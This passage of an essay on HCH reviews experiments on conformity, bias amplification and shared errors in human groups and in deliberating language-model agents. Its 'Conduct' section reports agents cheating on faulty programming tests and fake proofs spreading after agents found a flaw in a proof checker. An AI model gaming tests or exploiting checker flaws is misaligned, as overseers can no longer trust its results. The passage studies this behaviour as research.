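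They think averaging one's own guesses may still be useful on strictly personal matters, where nobody else knows enough. If Hugh wonders whether he would be happier in the country, strangers can tell him little, but asking many copies of him in different ways would at least average out his passing moods. HCH is partly meant for questions about what a person wants. For those questions, a leaning that all the copies share may be part of the right answer.

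### Arguments in disguise

Copies also send each other reasons, so a copy that notices a bad reason can correct an error that averaging would keep. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested how well people judge their own reasons when they don't recognize them as their own. They gave 237 people five short logic puzzles, each with five possible answers, and asked them to explain their choices. Participants then saw each puzzle again with an answer and explanation attributed to another participant, and could change their own answer.

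For one puzzle, the experimenters told each participant that she had given an answer she had not given, and presented her real answer and explanation as somebody else's. Among the participants who did not notice the swap, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers and 41% of the arguments for right ones. The share of them with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%. A second experiment with 174 people found a similar rejection rate of 58%.

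These figures exclude the 53% of participants who said afterwards that they had noticed the swap. People who had solved the puzzle were more likely to report noticing it. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover magazine article on the experiment, suggests that some of the remaining participants were paying little attention to the puzzles or to their own answers. Inattention alone would not explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

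The swap made participants think both that a stranger had written the argument and that they themselves had reached a different conclusion. Trouche and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the disagreement. People check an argument carefully when they disagree with its conclusion and skim it when they agree, whoever wrote it.

If they are right, hiding the author's name from a copy would achieve little. A copy of Hugh who reads Hugh's argument that a storm caused the shipwreck usually leans towards that answer already, and will skim the argument whether or not he knows who wrote it. He would read it more critically if he had worked on the question separately and concluded that the cause was a fire. An asker should therefore send each argument to a copy who has reached a different answer, if there is one. If every copy in the tree has reached the same answer, telling one to pretend to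 disagree may not have the same effect.

The asker should also not let the critical reader decide. The participants corrected 66% of wrong answers but gave up 41% of right ones, and they improved overall because most of them had started out wrong. If only 20% of answers had been wrong at the start, the same rates would have left

0.2 × 0.34 + 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 0.40,

or 40% of them wrong. A reader's objection is a good reason to look at an answer again, and a poor reason to replace it at once.

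### Whose number it is

The result was different when people saw estimates without reasons. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them another person's estimates and let them revise their own. For one country, they again swapped the two answers. Someone who had said 74 years, for example, would read that she had said 67 and that another participant had said 74. In the first experiment, 23% of people noticed the swap. The others favoured the number labelled as their own over the one they had actually chosen, and three further experiments found the same preference.

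People stick to an estimate they believe is their own even when they never had any reasons for it. Trouche and colleagues suggest that humans evolved to discount what others tell them because other people's interests differ from their own. Copies of Hugh have the same interests, so he would not need this caution among them, but he might keep the habit.

The estimate itself matters as well as its label. Trouche and colleagues describe an experiment by Nigel Harvey and Clare Harries in which people combined forecasts from several advisers and gave extra weight to their own earlier forecast, even when the experimenters attributed it to somebody else. A copy might therefore give too much weight to another copy's estimate, even if the asker presented it as a stranger's, because the number would look right to the copy.

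A message that begins "You concluded earlier that..." could be worse, because a copy who reads that he has already accepted a false conclusion might defend it skillfully. In other experiments of this kind, researchers secretly reversed people's answers to moral questions, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent is wrong. Many people missed the change and gave coherent, detailed arguments for the opposite of their original answers.

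Writing down their own answer first helped people in the line experiments, but it also gives them an estimate they may be reluctant to revise. Ilan Yaniv and Shoham Choshen-Hillel found that people used advisers' estimates in a largely unbiased way when they had formed no estimate of their own. A single person has to choose between making an independent estimate and weighing others' estimates without having one. HCH can do both, because some copies can make estimates without seeing anyone else's, and another copy, who has made none, can combine them.

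### Three memories and three people

When one copy summarizes a file for the next, the summary may drift towards what Hugh expected the file to contain. Mendonça (2020), in *The Social Amplification of Bias*, compared this drift within one person and between people. She had 150 people read 24 sentences, each giving a man's profession and two of his traits (for example, a doctor who was rich and eccentric). Of the 48 traits, 12 fitted the stereotype of the man's profession, such as "creative" for a designer. Participants then saw a list of traits and chose the ones they remembered.

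On the first attempt, people remembered an average of 16.1 traits that fitted the stereotype. By their third attempt, the average had risen to 17.4. Mendonça also gave each person's first answers to a second person as if they were the original sentences, then gave the second person's answers to a third. The third person remembered an average of 20.9. Compared with the original sentences, three attempts by one person added about five stereotyped traits, while a chain of three people added about nine.

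Copies of Hugh in a chain are in the same position as the three people, even though the copies all have the same mind. A copy who receives only the summary has nothing to compare it with, unlike a man who remembers a file he has read. The three people probably also differed in how strongly they held each stereotype. Copies do not, so a chain of Hughs would drift more predictably, as the iterated learning theorem implies.

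### Wanting to see green

The participants in that experiment had no wish to find designers creative. In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023) gave people a reason to hope for one answer and tracked its effect from person to person. Participants saw 100 blue and green dots for one second and earned money for correctly saying which colour there was more of. Some also earned a bonus for each green dot on the screen, and others for each blue one. The bonus did not depend on their answer, so answering correctly was the only way to increase their earnings.

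This is close to good faith, since nobody had a reason to give a false answer. Yet people who worked alone chose the colour they hoped for 56.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of an unbiased person. Others worked in networks of eight successive waves, with eight new people in each, and saw how many people in the previous wave had chosen the more popular colour. They chose the colour they hoped for 61.8% of the time, but they were also right more often than those who worked alone (64.6% of the time compared with 60.8%).

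Hardy and colleagues explain both changes with one equation. If k of the n people in the last wave chose green, the log-odds that the next person chooses green (the logarithm of the odds) are

α(k − n/2) + γ + β,

where α is the weight people give to others' choices, γ is the evidence from the dots and β is the pull of the bonus. Each wave adds γ and β again to choices that already contain them, so evidence and wishful thinking both build up.

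Suppose the dots are evenly balanced, so that γ is 0, and α and β are both 0.25. People in the first wave see nobody else's choices, and 56% of them choose green. If each later wave exactly matches its predicted average, the share rises to 59%, then 61%, and settles at 62%. The growth stops because people in each wave see a majority only slightly larger than the one seen by the wave before. The people in this model don't account for the bonus that earlier participants were also hoping for. If they did, they would discount the earlier choices and the bias would grow less.

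Plain HCH avoids this, because an asker can collect judgments from copies who never see one another's. But he can bring the problem back by taking a majority vote, which amplifies any slight leaning the copies share. If each copy independently chooses green 56.2% of the time on an evenly balanced display, a majority of nine chooses it 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 90% of the time. An asker who receives the count, 57 to 44, can see that the matter is close, but this information is lost if he receives only the word "green" and passes that up to the next asker.

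### Correcting the sample

Hardy and colleagues also tested an algorithm, which they call resampling, meant to keep the benefit of seeing other people's choices without the added bias. It gives each judgment a weight proportional to p/q, where q is the chance that the person who made it would make that judgment, given their estimated bias, and p is the chance that someone typical of the whole population would. It then draws the judgments shown to the next wave according to these weights.

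For example, suppose people in a network who all hope for green would choose green 70% of the time on some display, while the whole population would choose it 50% of the time. Each green judgment gets a weight of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and each blue one 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. If six of eight people chose green, the total weights are 4.3 for green and 3.3 for blue. People in the next wave then see four or five people in favour of green on average, instead of six. All the judgments still come from that network, and the calculation doesn't require the right answer.

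In an experiment with 2,464 people, half of the networks contained only people hoping for green and half only people hoping for blue. People who worked alone chose the colour they hoped for 54.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% in ordinary networks and 54.5% in resampled networks. Resampling therefore removed about four fifths of the increase seen in ordinary networks, but not the bias that each person started with. People were right 57.4% of the time alone, 63.0% in ordinary networks and 62.1% in resampled ones, so resampling reduced accuracy little, if at all.

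A third experiment was designed so that the judgments of the most biased people were the most likely to reach the next wave. This resembles the selection among messages that Wentworth feared would happen in a large tree. In this experiment, 57.6% of people's choices were the colour they hoped for, and resampling reduced this to 54.0%.

The program could tell that people in the green networks leaned towards green by comparing them with people who leaned towards blue, a comparison that a tree of copies doesn't allow. If everyone in the population were a copy of a man who hopes for green, p would lean as far towards green as q, all the weights would be equal and resampling would change nothing. To use the method, the designers of HCH would need judgments from other people, or a separate measurement of Hugh's biases on questions with known answers, which might be possible for dots. Hardy and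 colleagues warn that adjusting what people see may influence them less on complex topics that involve their identities and experiences.

### Errors that everyone reads

Messages can also pick up errors as they are passed on, when a copy transcribes a figure wrongly or misunderstands a sentence. Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, tested whether it matters where such errors occur. They put 600 people into groups of four and asked them to estimate the temperature of a room over 25 rounds. Everyone saw a thermometer that was always right, but the experimenters had warned them that it might not be. The scale ran from 50 to 250 and had no unit, and many readings seemed too hot for a room. In the first round, before anyone saw another person's estimate, people guessed about 14 to 18 degrees too low on average.

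From the second round on, participants also saw the others' previous estimates. One set of groups saw them exactly as entered. In a second set, the program changed each number by up to five degrees, separately for each reader, as if each reader had misread it differently. In a third set, the program changed each number once, so all readers saw the same wrong figure.

The experimenters counted how often groups were in a wrong consensus, meaning that their estimates lay close together around a value at least five degrees from the truth. Groups with stored errors spent 21.7% of rounds in a wrong consensus, groups that saw the true estimates 16.2%, and groups with separate errors 10.0%. The difference between the first two was small enough to be chance. About half of the groups in every condition reached a wrong consensus at some point, but those with stored errors stayed there longer. Separate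 errors therefore did no harm by this measure, and they seem to have helped groups leave a wrong consensus.

In both conditions with errors, people moved about half of the way towards the estimates they saw, so they did not trust one another more when the errors were stored. The formula for averages explains the difference between the two conditions. Any two members of a group of four see two of the same three numbers, so their errors have a correlation of about 2/3 when the error is in the stored number. With r = 2/3 and n = 4, the group's average keeps three quarters of the variance of a single member's error, compared with one quarter when the errors are separate and r = 0. Stored errors therefore added three times as much variance to the group's average, although they were no larger than the separate ones.

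In a tree, a summary that one copy writes and a thousand others read is a stored number of this kind, as is the record in versions of HCH that let copies reuse one another's workspaces. It would be safer to send each copy to the original document, or to have several copies write separate summaries and give each summary to different readers.

Separate reading may protect copies less than it protected these groups. It prevented errors from growing mainly when people's first estimates were only slightly too low. When those estimates were 15 or 25 degrees too low, the kind of error made no reliable difference. A group's average first mistake also predicted a member's later errors better than the member's own first mistake did. Four strangers' first mistakes partly cancel out, which would not happen with four copies of one person.

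Salahshour and colleagues gave the same task to two older language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Both reported less confidence when the messages contained errors, as people did, but unlike human groups, neither settled into lasting agreement on a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini mostly read the thermometer, and at least 96% of its first answers were within one degree of the truth. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes started far too low when set to answer more randomly, but it still ended up much more accurate than people. A false number in the shared record has little effect on a reader who trusts the thermometer, but copies of a person who doubts it would be as vulnerable as the participants were.

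Copies might also share errors that would otherwise be independent. In the experiment, a computer drew each reader's error at random. But if Hugh tends to read "the hull was sound at noon" as a statement about the whole day, every copy who reads the ship's log will make the same mistake, even when reading alone. An asker could guard against this by giving copies differently worded translations of the log, preferably written by people other than Hugh.

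## What language-model agents do when they deliberate

Researchers can run several copies of one language model together, which they can't yet do with a person. A model is a large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run it many times at once. Each run that receives and answers messages is an agent. Five agents of one model share the same knowledge and habits, as five copies of Hugh would, and researchers can read everything they write to each other. The agents have no career or reputation to protect, so if conformity came only from fear of the consequences, they shouldn't conform.

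Unlike a person, a model learned from the writing of millions of people, and its developers then trained it further to give answers that human raters liked. Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) argue in *Digital Pantheon* that this second stage makes models neutral and agreeable. They wanted agents that would negotiate like Belgian political parties, so they retrained a model on each party's manifesto to make it keep to that party's positions. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people talked with chatbots that disagreed with them about a motion. The average gap between their views fell from 3.5 points to 1.7, mostly because the chatbot changed its position. Agents may therefore yield to one another because of a habit from training that Hugh doesn't have.

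### Reconsidering alone

Agents often change their answers during a discussion, but they also change them when there is no discussion. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions to five agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. All five received the same prompt, with the model's randomness set to zero, yet they disagreed on 1,048 questions. Copies of a model are therefore less exact than the copies in HCH.

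For nearly all of these questions, each agent then answered again under three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the other four agents' answers, and after seeing those answers with reasons. Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone and 47% when they saw the others' answers, so the second figure by itself would greatly overstate the group's influence. To isolate that influence, Hao and colleagues took the 3,277 cases in which an agent had kept its answer when alone. In 960 of them (29.3%), the agent adopted another agent's answer after seeing the others' answers without reasons.

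Not all of this switching was bias. In 349 of the 960 cases the agent moved from a wrong answer to the right one, in 295 from the right answer to a wrong one, and in 316 from one wrong answer to another. When the researchers chose the other four answers themselves, agents' accuracy rose with the number of correct answers among the four, from 5.6% with none to 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. An instruction to think independently, given to the agents most likely to switch, reduced both good and bad changes and did not detectably improve accuracy.

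Exchanging reasons did not make the group's decisions more accurate than reconsidering alone. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both cases, but the exchange used 57% more text. An asker in HCH could thus get the same benefit by telling separate copies to think again. These results count against the view that conformity disappears when nobody has anything to fear, and they fit the view that copies keep the disposition to conform. They give the third view little support, since the exchange did not make the vote less accurate. These rates are for GPT-4o, however. On the same set of questions, reconsidering alone changed 12% of answers from one Chinese model and 74% from another.

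### Compliance and acceptance

Social psychologists distinguish public compliance, in which a person says what the group says, from private acceptance, in which the person comes to believe it. Some of the students in Asch's experiments admitted afterwards that they had only complied. Researchers have to rely on such admissions or on anonymous questionnaires when they study people, but they can examine the numbers a model computes as it answers.

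In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used questions with an unspoken middle step. For example, an agent has to name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia. To answer "Madrid", it must work out that the church is in Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. Three scripted agents then all answer "Rome", and a moderator asks the first agent again. They tested whether an agent that switches to "Rome" still works out Spain. Most of the questions on which agents gave in were less familiar than this one, such as the country of a person's birth, where the middle step is a city.

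To find the middle step, Ni and Zou used a technique that translates a model's internal state into the words it is close to producing. They measured how often the middle step ranked in the top 100 of the model's 128,000 or more vocabulary entries, then subtracted the rate for an unrelated place. A score of 0 means the middle step appeared no more often than chance, and a score near 1 means it almost always appeared. They tested four fairly small models, first with the agent's own earlier answer in view and then with it hidden.

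| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Score of those that gave in | Gave in, own answer hidden | Score of those that gave in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Many agents that gave the majority's answer were thus still computing a premise of the correct answer. In the two Qwen models, the premise could still affect the answer. When Ni and Zou pushed the internal state towards this premise, the original answer came back in 41% and 19% of attempts, compared with 8% and 9% when they pushed towards an unrelated place. The same push had no effect in Gemma or Llama. Ni and Zou conclude that the Qwen agents appear to show compliance without acceptance, but warn that representing a premise is not the same as believing it. A low score also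 doesn't show that an agent was persuaded, because three of the four models scored close to zero when a coordinator simply ordered agents to state a given answer.

If copies of Hugh gave in like this, an asker could receive the same wrong answer from ten copies who could each have given the right one. The experiment supports the view that copies inherit conformity, though the agents' conformity may come from training. The trigger also matters. Hiding the agents' own earlier answer from the conversation raised the rate at which the same Qwen3.5-4B agents gave in from 8% to 89%, but Llama gave in less when its answer was hidden. A fresh copy in HCH has no earlier answer to look back at, so the Qwen result is another reason to have him write one down first.

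The majority in this experiment was scripted. Ni and Zou also let three real copies of each model debate freely. Agents rarely dropped a right answer for another copy's wrong one on facts the model knew, and only Llama did so often enough to analyse. The 29 Llama agents that switched scored 0.20, so they too still represented the premise they had stopped using.

### More rounds

The idealized process gives people unlimited time, and the nearest equivalent for agents is a longer debate. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had two agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, debate 362 contested topics from an internet forum. Reza instructed one agent to reason from evidence and seek the truth, and the other to reason from values and persuade. The average similarity in meaning between their final statements, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892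 after seven.

Reza describes this as agreement that deepens with time, but the rise is only about a seventh of the typical variation between debates. Two statements on the same topic can also score high on such a scale while taking opposite sides, and the scale doesn't measure whether either is true. Instructions seem to have mattered more than time. When Reza told two agents running on another model to be contrarian, many of their debates ended without agreement after five rounds, and a consensus-building moderator brought the agents closer together.

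In Ni and Zou's experiments, the score for the original premise fell from 0.86 to 0.54 among Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave the majority's answer in three consecutive rounds. Compliance may turn into acceptance over time, as it did for Ruth in her marking meetings, but the premise could also have faded because the conversation had grown longer.

In the free debates, the most common answer among Qwen3.6-27B's copies was right 78% of the time after one round of exchange, but only 30% after two and 44% after three. Conformity did not cause the drop. Of 648 agents that had been right, 414 switched to an answer no other agent had given, and only two adopted another agent's answer. More time can evidently lead agents away from a right answer without any social bias. Ni and Zou could not explain the drop.

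### Beyond every starting view

Pokharel and Dantu (2026) found in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* that agents in a group often become more confident than its most confident member was at the start, which could not happen if they only averaged their opinions. Three agents running the same model read a patient's symptoms and gave probabilities for several diseases. Over five more rounds, each agent revised its probabilities after seeing its own last answer and one neighbour's. The researchers ran ten cases three times with each of three models. In 77% of the runs with Llama-3.1-70B, at least one agent's confidence in the correct disease rose more than 10 percentage points above the highest starting figure. The same happened in 23% and 27% of runs with the other two models.

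Pokharel and Dantu explain this by supposing that each agent has an anchor, a leaning of its own that keeps pulling on its answer. If x is an agent's confidence, y its neighbour's and b the anchor, then after one round

x′ = x − α(x − y) − β(x − b),

where α is the pull of the neighbour and β the pull of the anchor. Suppose all three agents start 60% sure of covid and have an anchor of 93%. The neighbour's pull is zero because they agree. With β at 0.34, the average estimate for Llama, their confidence rises to 71% after one round, 79% after two and 89% after five.

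On this account, what looks like a group shift is the group moving towards a view the model was already inclined to give. That is closer to the iterated learning theorem, in which a chain of Hughs drifts back to Hugh's prior, and it supports the view that copies inherit their leanings. The evidence is thin, though. Pokharel and Dantu inferred the anchors from the answers rather than looking for them inside the model, and Llama was the only model for which the equation predicted new runs clearly better than simple averaging did. Llama's groups also settled on the correct disease least often, in 43% of runs compared with 57% for each of the other models. No agents reconsidered alone for comparison, so the exchange may have contributed nothing.

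Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) did include that comparison in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They gave agents descriptions of Korean citizens and put them in groups of six to debate policy questions. Some groups started with everyone on one side, some with everyone on the other, and some evenly divided. On six of seven questions, all three kinds of group ended up with similar positions, whereas the like-minded groups in Colorado had moved further in the direction they already leaned.

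In five of six models, evenly divided groups reached nearly the same outcome as in a real debate even when each agent saw only its own earlier contributions. In this respect, the agents resembled Tesser's students.

### Conduct

Agents can pick up behavior from one another as well as opinions. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* by giving agents programming problems with a faulty test that only a forbidden trick could pass. About 7% of agents used the trick when working alone, and 94% did after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's trick. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is the best evidence here for the third view, because tests of single agents would have suggested that cheating was rare. Disposition still mattered, since one model, Claude Opus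 5.5, reported the faulty test every time it saw a teammate's accepted trick.

Copies of the same model can even split into camps. The news site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents worked on mathematical conjectures with a shared library. One agent found a flaw in the proof checker, and fake solutions spread to the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Meanwhile, other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints. Members of a standing assembly might divide in the same way after reading different messages.

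### Simulated citizens and real ones

Several research groups have compared agents that play citizens with the people who deliberated. In 2017, a deliberative poll in South Korea considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Before a three-day session, 59.3% of participants who took a side wanted to resume, and afterwards 59.2% did. Jang and colleagues simulated the debate with six recent models, using 498 agents built from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. Support for resuming moved by as much as 18 percentage points during the debate, and with every model a majority of agents wanted to halt construction. Agents that wrote alone ended within 9 points of those that debated.

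The simulation lacked the experts and moderators of the real session, so some difference was likely. All six models knew which way the real panel had gone, so the difference did not come from ignorance of the outcome.

Jang and colleagues also showed each agent the same argument against its own position, but varied who had supposedly made it. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when the argument was attributed to the agent's own previous turn. In every model, fewer switched when it was attributed to another participant than when it had no source. People in Trouche's experiments likewise favoured numbers labelled with their own name. However, Jang and colleagues could not rule out that the agents simply treated the label as an instruction.

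Changes in hostility between political parties are no easier to simulate. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used data from America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 voters. Participants' hostility towards the other party fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10 after the poll. In the simulation, five models played these voters and read balanced briefings. Hostility rose by 0.50 with GPT-5.1, hardly changed with DeepSeek V3, and fell by 1.04 to 1.42 with the other three models, five to seven times as much as in people.

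The simulated voters read but did not discuss, so this is a test of how they respond to information. It is flawed even as that, because hostility fell by 0.75 in both models Wali and Tayyab tried when they replaced the briefings with articles on pasta, gardening and chess.

People in citizens' assemblies usually move closer together in their views. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared survey answers from members of twelve assemblies with those from groups of five agents that discussed the same topics. The average distance between people's answers fell from 18.8 to 17.6, while the distance between agents' answers started at about 6.5 and rose by 0.3 or 0.4. Flechtner then gave agents value profiles drawn from real participants, which raised their starting distance to 27.7. People in the assemblies had come to agree more about policies than about the considerations behind them,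 whereas the agents with profiles came to agree more about considerations but not about policies.

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tested four conditions that psychological theories predict will increase group shift. Encouraging agents to express their values made them talk more but did not make their groups more extreme, and the other three conditions had no clear effect either.

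The simulations therefore exaggerate how far opinions move, sometimes reverse the direction, and mostly fail to reproduce group shift. If a group of agents stays moderate, that is no evidence that copies of a person would stay moderate too.

Some effects of deliberation may also be lost when a person talks to a model instead of to other people. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), conversations with a model changed people's beliefs in much the same way as deliberative polls had. But the polls had narrowed the spread of opinion and the gap between parties, while the conversations widened the spread and left the gap unchanged.

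### One model or several

The copies in a tree all have the same mind, so it matters whether groups of a single model do worse than mixed groups. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats with groups of three agents on the kind of card problem that Moshman and Geil used. Compared with people, the agents followed majorities more, settled on an answer earlier, and brought up less of what only one member had noticed.

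For three of the four models tested, groups that mixed models improved more on their average starting score than single-model groups did. Mixed groups were also more likely to finish below their best member's starting score (30% to 41% of them did, compared with 22% to 28% of single-model groups). Both differences came from the variety of first answers, since mixing models had no further effect once Tak and colleagues controlled for the number of different answers a group began with.

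Variety helps most clearly when every agent starts out wrong. Groups of three agents that shared one wrong answer raised their score by 10 percentage points on average, while groups with three different wrong answers raised it by 18. Copies of Hugh would usually resemble the groups that shared an answer, unless the asker gave them different material or methods.

Variety among agents has a limited effect. Flechtner's mixed groups, in which each agent used a different company's model, started only about half as far apart as people in the assemblies and then changed in the same way as single-model groups. Variety also does not protect a good answer once discussion begins. When one of Tak's three agents started out right and the other two wrong, the group ended up with a worse answer than that agent's first one about half the time.
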